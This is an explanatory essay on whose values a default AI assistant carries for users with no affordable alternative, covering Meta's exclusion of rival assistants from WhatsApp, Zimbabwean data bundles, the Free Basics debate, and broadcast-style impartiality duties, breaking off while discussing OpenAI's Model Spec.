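# Whose values a default AI assistant carries when its users have no alternative

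## How one assistant becomes the only one people can use

An AI assistant is a program that answers questions and carries out requests in everyday language. The best-known ones, including OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude and Meta AI, run on large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to continue whatever a person types. People use assistants for homework and recipes, but also ask them about elections, faith, contraception and family quarrels. No answer to these questions suits everyone, and the company behind the assistant has to decide how it will respond.

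A company's choices about its assistant have limited influence on people with an ordinary internet connection, because they can ask another assistant if they dislike an answer. But some people have a data package that covers only one app, so the assistant in that app is the only one they can use, and they have nothing to compare its answers with.

A *default assistant* is the assistant a person gets without choosing one. Usually it is also a *bundled assistant*, built into an app, phone or data plan the person already has. A *captive user* is someone who cannot get another assistant at a price they can afford. Whether a user is captive depends on their circumstances, so the same default assistant can be optional for one person and the only choice for another. For example, a student in Berlin may never use the Meta AI assistant built into WhatsApp, while a market trader in Harare may have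 no other assistant within reach.

The student and the trader differ in their *switching cost*, which is what it takes to move to another service in money, data, effort, skill or lost history. When switching costs are low, people can use two or more competing services at once, which economists call *multi-homing*.

### From written rules to a reply

A *behavioural specification* is a developer's written rules for how its assistant should behave, which the developer trains or instructs the model to follow. OpenAI publishes one called the Model Spec, and Anthropic publishes one it calls a constitution. Several steps lie between such a document and the words on a phone screen, and a single contested question can illustrate each one.

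Suppose a mother in Zimbabwe asks an AI assistant whether her family should insist on the full *roora* before her daughter marries. Roora is the bride price a groom and his relatives pay the bride's family. Some people value it as a bond between two families and a mark of respect, while others object that it puts a price on a woman.

A specification written for a worldwide product is unlikely to mention roora. It will more probably contain general rules, for instance that the assistant should present the main positions fairly where people disagree about values, and that it should support the equal treatment of women and men. These rules conflict on the mother's question. The assistant should lay out the views if roora is a matter of reasonable disagreement, but perhaps advise against it if it is a matter of equal treatment. The developer has to rank the rules or let the model weigh them,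 and deciding which questions are open to reasonable disagreement is itself a judgement about values.

Training comes next. The developer starts with a model that has learned to continue text from books and websites, then shows it examples of good replies, and then has people or another model compare pairs of replies and mark the better one. The specification guides those comparisons. In a common method, the developer fits a scoring function *r* to the marks, so that the chance of a rater preferring reply A to reply B depends only on the gap between their scores:

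P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If 60 raters in 100 prefer a reply advising the mother to drop the demand (A), and 40 prefer a reply explaining how to negotiate it (B), the gap between their scores, r(A) − r(B), is ln(60/40), or about 0.41. The developer then trains the model to favour high-scoring replies, with a penalty of weight β for departing from its earlier behaviour. At the mathematical optimum, this step multiplies the odds of A against B by e^((r(A) − r(B))/β). With β at 0.1, a common setting, the factor is about 58. A model that used to give the two replies equally often would now give A about 98 times in 100. Real training involves many more replies and stops short of the optimum, but the example shows how a modest majority among raters can lead the product to give their preferred reply almost every time.

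System instructions come next. The company running the service writes this text, even when another company supplies the model, and places it before each conversation, normally out of the user's sight. The instructions may set the assistant's name, its tone, the topics it should avoid and the length of its replies. Even a design choice, such as keeping answers short for a phone screen, could reduce an answer about roora from three sides to one. In WhatsApp, Meta both supplies the model and runs the service.

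A user who asks a question without adding instructions of her own gets the assistant's default reply. The mother might get a different answer if she asked for advice in keeping with her church or for the strongest case on each side, but she would have to know that she could.

An assistant has a *lean* if its answers consistently favour one side of a question on which people disagree. Establishing a lean takes many questions, so one reply about roora proves little about the assistant. A lean can come from the specification, but also from the text in the first stage of training, from the raters, or from a rule that the model learned imperfectly. Some researchers try to avoid a single worldwide lean through *pluralistic alignment*, which means designing an assistant to serve people with differing values. Such an assistant may show several views, adapt to the user, or reflect a population's spread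 of views.

### Routes to a single assistant

The cheapest way to get online in many countries is an *app bundle*, a data package that works only for named apps. In South Africa, for example, the operator Telkom began selling a package of WhatsApp access and voice minutes on 1 April 2026, for a day, a week or a month at a time. Buyers pay for the data in an app bundle, whereas with *zero-rating* the operator does not charge for the data that certain apps or sites use. A person's *free tier* is everything they can use without paying for general data, including zero-rated apps and sites.

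Assistants also reach people through phone makers, which install them before the sale, sometimes with a trial of a paid version. Google (2026) offers buyers of phones from Tecno, a brand with a large African market, three free months of a Google One membership. Redeeming the offer requires a Google Payments account with a qualifying form of payment, which excludes people without one. Operators also make deals directly with AI companies and give subscriptions to their customers.

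Each of these arrangements can still leave people a choice of assistants. Someone who buys a WhatsApp bundle would have a choice if several assistants answered messages on WhatsApp, as they did until January 2026. People lose that choice when their package covers a single app and the app's owner keeps rival assistants out.

### Meta's rule on rival assistants

OpenAI brought ChatGPT to WhatsApp in December 2024. Users saved a phone number and messaged it like any other contact, without installing a new app or using any data beyond what WhatsApp used. More than 50 million people used the service, according to an OpenAI figure reported in *ChatGPT No Longer Available on WhatsApp* by the Zimbabwean technology site Techzim. The service ended on 15 January 2026. Microsoft's Copilot, Perplexity, Luzia and Poke also withdrew, which left Meta AI as the only major assistant on the platform.

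The cause was a change in the terms of the WhatsApp Business Platform, the interface through which companies exchange messages with WhatsApp users. The terms define "AI Providers" as developers of language models, general-purpose assistants and similar technologies who offer certain services on the platform. According to Meta's *New pricing policy for AI Providers leveraging the WhatsApp Business Platform* (2026), since 15 January 2026 these providers may offer general-purpose assistants only where the law requires Meta to permit them. The restriction does not apply to Meta AI, which is Meta's own feature.

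Meta updated its list of those places on 15 October 2026. It contains 32 countries.

| Where Meta admits rival assistants | In effect from | What Meta charges the provider |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | 16 February 2026 | A fee per message until 12 May 2026; nothing since |
| Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Cyprus, Czech Republic, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, France, Germany, Greece, Hungary, Iceland, Ireland, Latvia, Liechtenstein, Lithuania, Luxembourg, Malta, Netherlands, Norway, Poland, Portugal, Romania, Slovakia, Slovenia, Spain, Sweden | 11 March 2026 | A fee per message until 12 May 2026; nothing since |
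| Brazil | 11 March 2026 | A fee per message |
| Türkiye | 15 October 2026 | Nothing |

Italy and the 29 countries in the second row make up the European Economic Area, which is the European Union plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. The list omits all of Africa, India and the rest of South, East and South-East Asia, and all of Latin America except Brazil. It also omits the United Kingdom, Switzerland, the United States, Canada and Australia.

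Where Meta must admit rival assistants to WhatsApp depends on the reach of regulators, particularly competition authorities, rather than on users' need. *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp AI rival access in 5 days* (Stan, 2026) reports that the EU ordered Meta in June 2026 to let rival assistants back in. Most people in Luxembourg who want ChatGPT can open it in a browser, but many people who relied on the WhatsApp version live where Meta has no duty to admit it.

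A provider may also decide not to return to a country even after Meta permits it to. In Brazil, the fee gives it a reason. Meta charges for each message the provider sends, so an assistant that answers one prompt in three messages incurs three charges. These charges are awkward for a provider whose assistant is free to use.

### A WhatsApp-only user in Zimbabwe

The rule can limit what a user in Zimbabwe has access to, because WhatsApp-only packages are a mainstay of the mobile market there. Techzim's report on ChatGPT's departure from WhatsApp said that millions of people across Africa rely on such packages because they can't afford the open internet. A chatbot inside WhatsApp had given them access to study aids, business tools and general information that their packages otherwise didn't cover.

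Prices explain part of this. Paynow's *WhatsApp on a Budget*, an undated guide from a company that sells airtime online, lists bundles from Econet, one of the country's mobile operators. Techzim's *NetOne WhatsApp Bundles No Longer Support WhatsApp Calls* (2025) lists bundles from the state-owned operator NetOne. Daily News' *Econet launches XtraData Bundles, doubling data value for its customers* (2026) provides a July 2026 comparison for general data.

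| Package | Price (US$) | Data | Price per 1,000 MB (US$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Econet, WhatsApp only, one week | 0.50 | 70 MB | 7.14 |
| NetOne, WhatsApp only, one week | 1.50 | 250 MB | 6.00 |
| Econet, WhatsApp only, one month | 7.00 | 1,500 MB, of which 300 MB off-peak | 4.67 |
| Econet XtraData, any app or site | 5.00 | 5 GB, of which half is a bonus | 1.00 |

The WhatsApp bundles cost several times more per megabyte than general data, though the comparison is rough because the prices date from different months. Their advantage is the low upfront price. A person with 50 cents can buy a week of WhatsApp but cannot buy a tenth of an XtraData bundle. If people stay on WhatsApp because they are short of cash on the day, a lower price per gigabyte will not help them leave unless operators also sell general data in very small amounts.

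NetOne has begun to do something like this. Its Freedom Bundles, which combine calls, texts and browsing, start at US$0.20, according to Telecompaper's *NetOne launches 'Freedom Bundles' for budget-conscious customers*. That is less than Econet's cheapest dollar-priced WhatsApp bundle. Typed questions and answers use little data, so even a small browsing allowance might let someone use a second assistant's website now and then, though perhaps not download its app. Because such packages exist, we can't assume that every buyer of a WhatsApp bundle has no alternative.

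Traffic figures require similar caution. Zimbabwe's networks carried a record 191.73 petabytes in the second quarter of 2026, and allAfrica's *Zimbabwe* (2026) named YouTube and Facebook alongside WhatsApp among the platforms behind the demand. Many Zimbabweans evidently have data that works outside WhatsApp, but total traffic reflects heavy video users far more than people who buy 70 megabytes at a time.

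Meta AI probably runs on the WhatsApp-only bundles, although the direct evidence is thin and old. When the assistant reached Zimbabwe in 2024, a reader commented under Techzim's report that it worked with "my regular WhatsApp bundles". In a later article on custom chatbots, Techzim assumed that people who could afford only WhatsApp bundles would be able to use Meta AI, and suggested that it might do for them what Google Search does for others. The descriptions of the Econet and NetOne bundles do not mention Meta AI, but a conversation with it looks to the user like any other WhatsApp chat, so a package that covers text messages should cover it.

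That could change, because the operator decides which parts of WhatsApp a bundle includes. In October 2025 Techzim reported that NetOne had stopped WhatsApp voice and video calls on its cheaper bundles, as Econet had done before. Customers could still send text, pictures, videos and documents. An operator that can exclude calls from a bundle while keeping messages may be able to exclude an assistant too.

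Using Meta AI on such a bundle counts against the same small data allowance as messages to relatives. Econet's smallest daily package in local currency holds four megabytes, which is enough for text but hardly enough for generated pictures.

Language further limits who can use the assistant. Bizcommunity noted that Meta launched it in English in seven African countries, including Zimbabwe. When Techzim's writer greeted it in Shona, Zimbabwe's most widely spoken language, it offered translations instead of returning the greeting. Those tests are from 2024, and models have improved a great deal since. Still, the tests show that a person can have access to an assistant and be unable to ask it about roora in her own language.

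To return to ChatGPT, the same user needs general data, and her old conversations stay frozen in the WhatsApp thread. Techzim advised readers against unofficial bots that claimed to restore the service, because using them could lead WhatsApp to ban the user's number, a severe penalty for someone whose whole connection runs through WhatsApp. The site also found no ChatGPT bundle from Econet or NetOne. It pointed to EcoChat, a local service that had experimented with AI by text message and by USSD, the short codes that work on basic phones without internet data. She can keep Meta AI without doing anything, because it is built into WhatsApp.

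The WhatsApp-only user may be getting a second assistant. In November 2025 Google and Cassava Technologies, a company with close ties to Econet, announced a plan to let Africans use Gemini without spending mobile data. Woodward (2025), in *Partnering with Cassava Technologies to bring Gemini to millions across Africa*, and Cassava's own announcement both promised this to "eligible users", without defining eligibility or listing countries. Econet has since promised its customers six free months of Gemini starting in May, with no mention of free data, according to Business Times' *Econet launches dedicated AI unit to drive digital transformation*. By August 2026 ITWeb's *Econet targets Zim enterprise cloud market* described the offer as a way to encourage businesses to use AI. A free subscription does not help someone who cannot afford the data to open the app, whereas data-free Gemini would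 give the WhatsApp-only user a second opinion at no cost.

### Defaults that people can leave

Elsewhere, companies promote particular assistants heavily without leaving people stuck with them. In India, the operator Airtel gave its roughly 360 million customers a free year of Perplexity's paid plan in July 2025. Reliance Jio followed in October with 18 free months of Google's AI Pro plan, at first for customers aged 18 to 25 on its unlimited 5G tariffs. In November, OpenAI made its ChatGPT Go plan free for a year to people in India who signed up, whichever operator they used. A Jio customer with a 5G tariff has general data, so they can use ChatGPT as well as Gemini from the day the offer starts. Some people may find it harder to switch when the free period ends, because one company holds their documents and past conversations, but switching would still be much easier than going without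 data. Indians who buy little or no general data have less choice, since Meta does not allow rival assistants on WhatsApp there.

In Central Asia, the offers concern data. The Kyrgyz operator O! has not charged for ChatGPT traffic on any of its plans since 25 May 2023. Its announcement names no other assistant, so the tariff favours OpenAI. Customers who have used up their data allowance have a reason to stay with ChatGPT, though those with data left can use another assistant and pay for the traffic.

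In neighbouring Uzbekistan, Beeline chose a broader list. Its bAIram tariff, at 60,000 Uzbek som a month (a little under US$5), zero-rated ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity, DeepSeek and other services at its launch in August 2025, according to UzDaily's sponsored article *Beeline Uzbekistan Launches the First Tariff with Unlimited Internet for AI Services* (2025). A related plan also offers unlimited data for ChatGPT, Claude and other assistants, according to Beeline Uzbekistan's page *bAIram+*. Here zero-rating makes it easier to use several assistants, because asking a second one uses none of the customer's data allowance. The operator still picks the list, and customers must be able to afford the monthly fee.

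In China, people can easily switch assistants but may still have little choice about the political values those assistants carry. In early 2025 Huawei, Honor, Oppo and other phone makers added models from the Chinese company DeepSeek to the assistants on their phones. DeepSeek publishes its models for others to run, so a phone maker can add its own system instructions to a model DeepSeek has trained, and the phone's owner may not know which company shaped a given reply. These users are not captive by the usual measure, since they can download ByteDance's Doubao, Alibaba's Qwen or another Chinese assistant. But Chinese rules require every public service of this kind to uphold "core socialist values", and the main American assistants do not officially operate in the country. Someone who switches from DeepSeek to Doubao may get a better recipe or a friendlier tone, but is likely to get much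 the same answer about the status of Taiwan.

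## The view that a free assistant is better than none

The simplest defence of a sole assistant is that its users would otherwise have none. On this view, a company that makes an assistant available to poor people helps them, and it may choose the assistant's values so long as the product is safe and honest. Executives and economists worked out most of the argument in the 2010s, in a dispute about internet access.

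### From Free Basics to chatbots

Facebook, now Meta, unveiled Internet.org in 2013 and renamed it Free Basics in 2015. It let customers of partner operators open a limited set of websites on subjects such as health, jobs and education without paying for data. Critics in India objected that this broke net neutrality, the principle that operators should treat all online content alike. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, replied in a post that for someone who can't afford to pay, "it is always better to have some access than none at all" (quoted in The Quint's *Mark Zuckerberg Speaks Out Against the Internet.Org Backlash*). Later that year, in *Free Basics protects net neutrality*, Zuckerberg (2015) compared the service to a public library, which does good without stocking every book.

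The economist Scott Wallsten (2016) argued that an extra option at a price of zero makes people better off. The reasoning fits in one line. Let S be everything a person can already do with her phone and her money, let a be the new free service, and let u measure how much she values each option. She picks the best one available, so

max u over (S and a) ≥ max u over S

A user who dislikes a new free service can ignore it and lose nothing, but only if all her existing options stay available at the same price. The service makes her better off only if she can judge what it is worth. Someone who tries a free weather site soon learns whether its forecasts are any good, but someone who asks an assistant about a drug dose or a bride price may never find out that the answer was wrong or one-sided.

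An operator's decision to give a service away also doesn't prove that customers value it. *The Economics of Zero-rating and Net Neutrality* (2017) models a single internet provider with limited network capacity and two content companies competing for its customers. The provider may zero-rate content that customers find either very attractive or very unattractive. Consumers gain when the content is very attractive, but the welfare of society as a whole may fall when it is very unattractive.

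Defenders also stress that nobody has to accept the offer. Gerald Faulhaber, an emeritus professor of business economics, told the Wharton business school's magazine, Knowledge at Wharton, that customers could take Facebook's Free Basics or the full internet and so had more choice than before. Soumya Sen, a professor of information science, told the magazine that the intended users should decide, rather than officials or consumer advocates acting for them. Kartik Hosanagar, a Wharton professor, also supported the programme, but called it "clearly anti-competitive" and thought Facebook should have promoted its products through a truly open service.

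The last step concerns cost. "It's too expensive to make the whole internet free," Zuckerberg wrote in an exchange reported in *Zuckerberg internet org response net neutrality india*. In The Hill's *For broadband 'zero rating,' it doesn't have to be all or nothing*, Wallsten explained that offering a minimal service lets an operator sell to someone who might otherwise have bought nothing, or stand out from larger rivals. Every added duty reduces that return, and a strict enough rule leads the operator to withdraw the offer. In February 2016, for example, India's telecoms regulator banned discriminatory data pricing on a Monday, and Facebook announced the withdrawal of Free Basics that Thursday.

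Development organisations now make a similar case for AI, with higher stakes. According to Evidence Action's *Whats App DTC*, half the world lacks essential health services, and a WhatsApp chatbot could help people know when to seek care. Vota (2025), in *When Does NOT Using AI in LMIC Healthcare Become Unethical?*, went further, predicting that withholding AI from poor countries' health systems would soon be as indefensible as denying any other life-saving treatment. Mark Suzman, who runs the Gates Foundation, a large funder of global health, wants work on AI in neglected languages to go "full speed ahead". Pollard (2026), in *Gates Foundation launches coalition to build more representative language data sets*, reported that Suzman would want this even if all development of new models stopped.

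### The size of the gap

The best cross-country figures come from a World Bank working paper, *Who on Earth Is Using Generative AI?* (Liu, Huang and Wang, 2025), which estimated use from website traffic in April 2025.

| Countries by income | Internet users who use ChatGPT | Monthly visits per internet user to the 60 most-visited AI tools |
|---|---|---|
| High | 24% | 1.9 |
| Upper-middle | 5.8% | 0.5 |
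| Lower-middle | 4.7% | 0.4 |
| Low | 0.7% | 0.08 |

An internet user in a high-income country was thus about 34 times as likely to use ChatGPT as one in a low-income country. The gap would be wider across whole populations, since a smaller share of people in poor countries are online. But these figures measure website traffic, which excludes the use of assistants built into other services, such as Meta AI in WhatsApp, so they cannot show how many people already depend on a bundled assistant.

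Newer evidence on the trend is mixed. According to a Center for Global Development post, the gap in ChatGPT use seemed to shrink between 2024 and 2025 but was growing in more recent data from Microsoft. In the World Bank paper, high-income countries were pulling ahead, with 60% of ChatGPT's new users in the year to April 2025, compared with 0.3% in low-income countries. National averages also shouldn't be read as evidence about the poor, according to the post, because early users in poor countries tend to be wealthy. That would explain why Claude users in low-adoption countries are more likely than others to want help with programming.

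### Assistants for phones without internet

The premise that people would otherwise have nothing is most plausible for owners of basic phones. According to the Center for Global Development's *SMS Charges May Be Inhibiting the Use of AI*, about 1.7 billion phones have no active internet service, and their owners include roughly a billion people AI has not yet reached. These phones can send and receive text messages of up to 160 characters, so a service can pass a texted question to a model and text back the reply.

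The main obstacle is what operators charge the service for each text. The lowest prices the post's author could find ranged from 8 cents per 100 messages in Ghana to $44.75 in Pakistan, with a median of $5.33. At the median, the message charge makes up 98% of the cost of a reply, even if the service uses OpenAI's GPT-5, a frontier model at the time. Ten one-message replies at that price cost the service 53 cents to deliver, a little more than Econet charges a Zimbabwean for a week of WhatsApp. Network costs probably don't explain the price, because where governments cap what operators charge each other for delivering a text, the average is 6 cents per 100.

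Some mobile operators have started selling their own chatbots. Africell sells one by text message in Angola and Sierra Leone, with special pricing and a single AI model that Africell chooses. This gives customers with basic phones an assistant they would otherwise lack. The post argues for offering low message prices to every service, so that local entrepreneurs could compete and customers could choose. Voice assistants that answer ordinary phone calls would suit people who read little, but they still cost too much to run widely.

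### What trials have measured

The strongest results come from health care. OpenAI and Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi, studied nearly 40,000 patient visits at 15 of them to test AI Consult, a tool that advised the clinicians. Devex's *Africa’s AI health moment is here. The evidence says proceed carefully* reports that the tool cut diagnostic errors by 16% and treatment errors by 13%. Those percentages measure clinicians' mistakes, which matter to patients, but not whether patients recovered. The patients also had a trained person between them and the model, unlike someone who asks Meta AI about a rash.

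*Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings* (2026) compared several models' answers to health questions with those of local clinicians. Gemini-2 averaged 4.49 out of 5 across 11 quality measures and beat general practitioners by 0.83 points on average. The models did slightly worse in Kinyarwanda, Rwanda's main language, but still outscored the clinicians and cost less than 1/500 as much per answer. This supports the claim that an assistant can give good health advice where doctors are scarce, but it doesn't show whether people ask the right question or act on the reply.

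In schooling, how much an assistant helps depends heavily on the setting. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) reviews randomised trials, including one in Sierra Leone that tested an assistant as part of lessons. It assigned 48 mathematics classrooms, with 1,763 pupils, either to normal teaching or to using Gemini's Guided Learning feature in half of each week's lessons for eight weeks. A trial at the University of Nottingham came closer to a person studying alone. In that trial, 572 students learned some Esperanto, and those with ChatGPT attempted fewer practice questions than those with only a web browser and did no better on a later unaided test. Students at a British university may differ from users who have no alternative, but the finding is a reason not to count access to an assistant as learning.

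Usage is weaker but more direct evidence that poor people value these tools. According to the Center for Global Development post, a group of teachers in Sierra Leone used a custom chatbot more often than web search, mostly to look up facts but also for help with insurance claims and difficult conversations with supervisors. For farming, Zuckerberg's evidence in 2015 was the story of one man in Maharashtra who found weather forecasts and crop prices through Free Basics. A randomised comparison of harvests or incomes would be a much better test of the farming advice that funders now pay for.

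### Duties that defenders accept

Few defenders of free access want providers to have no obligations. In *Zero Rating Kick Starting Internet Ecosystems in Developing Countries*, Carew (2015) opposed bans on zero rating but wanted programmes to be transparent, open to all mobile operators and regularly evaluated, with public reporting. The economist Jeffrey Eisenach thought broad bans would do consumers more harm than good, but he asked regulators to stay vigilant.

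The premise that users gain requires an assistant to be safe and accurate, because wrong advice about a dose can leave a person worse off than no answer. The premise that nobody is forced to use the assistant requires disclosure of who runs it and what it is for, because people cannot sensibly turn it down without knowing this. The argument does not support a duty of impartiality on contested questions, a right for users to set the assistant's values, or an obligation to carry rival assistants. Under this argument, a provider could let its assistant advise the Zimbabwean mother against asking for roora, as long as the assistant got the law right and told her whose product she was using.

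Zuckerberg's comparison to a library is weak on this point, because even a small library holds books by authors who disagree, and the reader can see who wrote each one. An assistant usually gives one answer, in the same voice whether the question is how malaria spreads or whom to marry.

The claim that duties raise costs is also stronger for some operators than for others. A reply that sets out three views of roora in three text messages costs about 16 cents to deliver at the median price, compared with 5 cents for one view in one message. The price of one text would buy enough mobile data to send more than 58,000 messages of similar length. So an operator like Africell could fairly object to the delivery cost of presenting several views, but Meta could hardly do the same. Meta would still have to pay for testing in many languages, but it would have to do much of that testing anyway to meet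 the duties of safety and accuracy.

### Whether the alternative is nothing

Critics of Free Basics mostly accepted that some access is better than none, but denied that those were the only choices. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, made this argument in a statement quoted by Fortune (2015), and pointed out that Facebook could have offered the whole internet with a cap on speed or data. Global Voices (2015) reported that Nikhil Pahwa, an Indian net neutrality campaigner, noted that the operator Aircel had already begun giving people the full internet for free.

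The Alliance for Affordable Internet's 2015–2016 survey of 8,000 mobile internet users in eight countries provides some data relevant to the objection. Nearly nine in ten had been online before they used a zero-rated plan. If a free service had to have limits, 82% preferred the full internet with a cap on time or data to a fixed set of sites. However, the survey covered only people who already used mobile internet, so it could not show how many people would otherwise have had no internet access.

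For many owners of basic phones, the alternative to an operator's bundled chatbot is still no assistant. WhatsApp users, by contrast, could choose among several assistants until Meta's new terms took effect in January 2026. Wallsten's reasoning supports Meta's decision to add its own assistant but counts against removing the others, because losing options cannot make a person better off. The new terms are also hard to reconcile with Zuckerberg's defence of Free Basics, which rested partly on its being open to any developer. Meta could reply that it pays to run WhatsApp and owes competitors no place there, but that is an argument about property rather than about helping people who would otherwise have no assistant.

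People also have sources of advice other than software, so a free health chatbot may either add to a visit to a nurse or pharmacist or replace it. Healthbeat's *Is chatbot therapy better than nothing where care is scarce?* concludes "maybe" for Nigeria, which has few psychiatrists. One researcher told the newsletter that a chatbot can't replace human care and that companies have an incentive to keep people engaged.

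### What a free supplier leaves behind

Even a person who gains from a free assistant today may have fewer options later because of it. Much of the 2026 debate about this concerned a four-year, $200 million partnership that Anthropic and the Gates Foundation announced in May. Anthropic's half consists of technical support and credits for using Claude, and the foundation contributes grants and expertise. Anthropic said it aimed to extend AI's benefits "in areas where markets alone will not". The plans include literacy and numeracy apps for sub-Saharan Africa and India, work with health ministries, and improvements to Claude's knowledge of farming. Pupils and patients who use the results will not have chosen Claude, so it will be their default assistant even though no phone company bundled it.

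George (2026), in *Without an Exit Plan, AI Partnerships Risk Becoming the New Tied Aid*, compared such deals to aid that recipients must spend on the donor country's goods, a practice that can raise project costs by 15 to 30%. A ministry with free credits can still use another model, but the credits work with only one supplier, and by the time they run out the ministry has trained its staff and arranged its data around that supplier. Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026), in *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, added that the vendor would develop the benchmarks for judging its own model. They proposed independent evaluation and open test materials that work with any model. Their organisation, Eticas, found fewer than twenty published audits and assessments of deployed systems across the global South in a decade. Eticas carries out such evaluations itself, but its count suggests that funders rarely check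 whether users gain.

A sole supplier can also fail for reasons unrelated to its users. Vota (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO Is Digital Dependency Disguised as Funding*, pointed out that Anthropic switched off its two newest models for every customer from 12 June to 1 July 2026, after the US government barred foreign nationals from using them. Older models kept running, so most clinics and ministries using Claude probably saw little disruption. A year earlier, Vota had called withholding AI from poor health systems indefensible. The two positions are compatible, because a person can want the tools delivered quickly and still object to the terms.

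A Gates Foundation director told Reuters that governments' fears of being locked in had shaped the partnership, and that the African language data it pays for would be public. Another developer could use that data to build a competing assistant, which weakens the objection. The partnership also weakens the claim that extra duties end free offers, since Anthropic agreed to fund public goods that may help its rivals.

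Rwanda's separate three-year agreement with Anthropic, signed in February 2026, gives government developers Claude, training and credits. *Is Anthropic building Rwanda’s AI future* (Harris, 2026) reports two opposing reactions. The law professor Anupam Chander welcomed the agreement because access to frontier models could keep African countries from falling further behind, while the researcher Ayantola Alayande called it "market capture". George noted that the public announcement does not specify what Rwanda will pay once the credits run out or what rights it has to leave. Without those terms, outsiders can't tell how much of its freedom to choose later Rwanda has given up in exchange for free access now.

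## The view that a sole provider must be impartial

A company may do people a favour by giving them an assistant and still owe them fair answers. Media law has a long tradition that whoever controls a scarce channel must not use it to push their own side. The duty comes from controlling the channel, so it applies even if the service is free and people are glad to have it. The only radio station in a valley has this duty because its listeners cannot tune to another, whereas a bookshop in a city full of bookshops can sell only socialist books without wronging anyone.

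### Radio, newspapers and television

Two radio stations on the same frequency interfere with each other, so the US government licenses stations and turns other applicants away. In 1949 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which grants the licences, set out what became known as the fairness doctrine. Stations had to give reasonable time to controversial issues of public importance and to air opposing views on them. They could choose the speakers and balance one programme with another later in the week. A related rule gave people the right to reply on air if a station had attacked their character.

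In November 1964 a small station in Red Lion, Pennsylvania, broadcast an attack by the preacher Billy James Hargis on the journalist Fred Cook. The station refused Cook free time to reply, and the FCC ordered it to give him some. The Supreme Court unanimously sided with the FCC in *Red Lion Broadcasting Co. v. FCC* (1969). It reasoned that far more people want to broadcast than there are frequencies, so a licence holder has no better claim to speak than those who were refused a licence. The government may therefore treat the licence holder as a trustee for the rest of the community. The Court put "the right of the viewers and listeners" above that of the broadcasters.

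Five years later the same Court reached the opposite result for newspapers. A Florida law required any paper that attacked an election candidate to print the candidate's reply free of charge. The Miami Herald had criticised Pat Tornillo, a teachers' union leader running for the state legislature, and refused to print his replies. Tornillo's side argued that most cities now had only one daily paper, whose owner decided what residents could read. In *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974) the justices described this argument at length but unanimously struck down the law. They held that printing a required reply takes up space and money and might lead editors to avoid controversy. They also held that choosing what to print is the editors' job, even when a reply would cost the paper nothing.

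The FCC dropped the fairness doctrine in 1987 because it had concluded that there were now many more stations and that the doctrine discouraged them from covering controversial subjects. The journalist Fred Friendly also reported that Democratic Party officials had used the doctrine against right-wing stations in the 1960s, encouraging complaints in the hope that the cost of answering them would quieten the stations.

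Britain has required "due impartiality" from commercial television since 1954, now under the Communications Act 2003. Ofcom, the regulator, interprets "due" as appropriate to the subject and the programme, so broadcasters need not give every view equal time. On major political matters, they must include a wide range of significant views and give each due weight. The Act also bars them from expressing their own opinions on political controversies in their programmes. British newspapers are free to be partisan. Parliament kept the television rules after viewers gained hundreds of channels, so scarcity can't be the only reason for them. Defenders also point to television's reach and the trust people place in it.

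### Whether scarcity reasoning fits a bundled assistant

The comparison with Red Lion works well from the user's side. A trader in Harare who can afford only a WhatsApp bundle cannot switch to another assistant, just as a listener in the valley cannot find another station. But the scarcity has different causes. Physics limits radio frequencies, whereas WhatsApp carried several assistants at once until Meta changed its terms, and the rest of the scarcity comes from poverty and the price of data. Meta's position is therefore closer to that of the only newspaper in town, which the US Supreme Court refused to regulate.

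An American court might well protect Meta in the same way. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, note that the Supreme Court has treated platforms' content moderation as protected speech. But this limits only what the US government can compel. It does not settle what Meta owes its users or bind lawmakers in Zimbabwe. Meta's part in creating the shortage of assistants may even strengthen the users' moral claim, since broadcasters did not create the shortage of frequencies. Meta could also escape the duty by letting rivals back in, which no radio station could do.

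American law on cable television takes a middle course. In *Turner Broadcasting v. FCC* (1994), the Supreme Court declined to apply the Red Lion reasoning to cable, but accepted that an operator controlling the wire into a home has bottleneck control over the programmes that reach it. Three years later, the Court upheld a law that required cable companies to carry local stations but left the companies' own programmes alone.

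An impartiality duty would also work differently for an assistant. A radio station could air a critic on Monday and a defender on Thursday, but someone who asks an assistant once about a bride price gets one reply, so that reply has to contain any balance. Enforcement would be harder because the replies are private. Anyone in range could hear Hargis attack Cook, whereas a politician may never learn what an assistant tells voters about her. But the burden that worried the justices in *Tornillo* is small here, since an extra paragraph of text displaces nothing else.

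Those who enforce impartiality may also use that power to favor their own side, a danger Friendly described. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit*, argue that the methods developers use to make models safe work equally well for censorship by states or by the developers themselves. China's regulator reportedly requires companies to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that a model must decline, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Elon Musk publicly promised to "fix" answers from Grok, his company's assistant, that he disagreed with.

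A duty of impartiality would forbid what Musk did, but a government with the power to define impartiality could move closer to what China does. In the United States, the Trump administration has pushed for rules requiring government contractors to use politically "neutral" models. The Decoder's *Meta updates its AI chatbots to block conversations with teens* describes this as largely a pretext for spreading the administration's own views. Ball and Hackemann would rather rely on competing models and better audits. Competition doesn't help captive users until they can reach a competitor, so for them a duty of impartiality would need an enforcer independent of both the company and the government.

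### What the companies' own rules require

OpenAI published the latest version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the company retired most of its guidance on style but kept the default that the model should approach questions objectively. Users and developers can ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not assume they want one just because they would probably like to hear it.

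In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new texts line by line and found them similar in philosophy and practice, so the detailed wording of the October 2025 version is a reasonable guide. In that version, OpenAI (2025) told the model never to steer users towards an agenda of its own, and counted leaving out viewpoints as a form of steering. The model should follow the evidence on factual questions. On moral questions such as euthanasia, it should generally describe laws, social norms and cultural perspectives without taking a stance, though it should plainly call slavery and genocide wrong.

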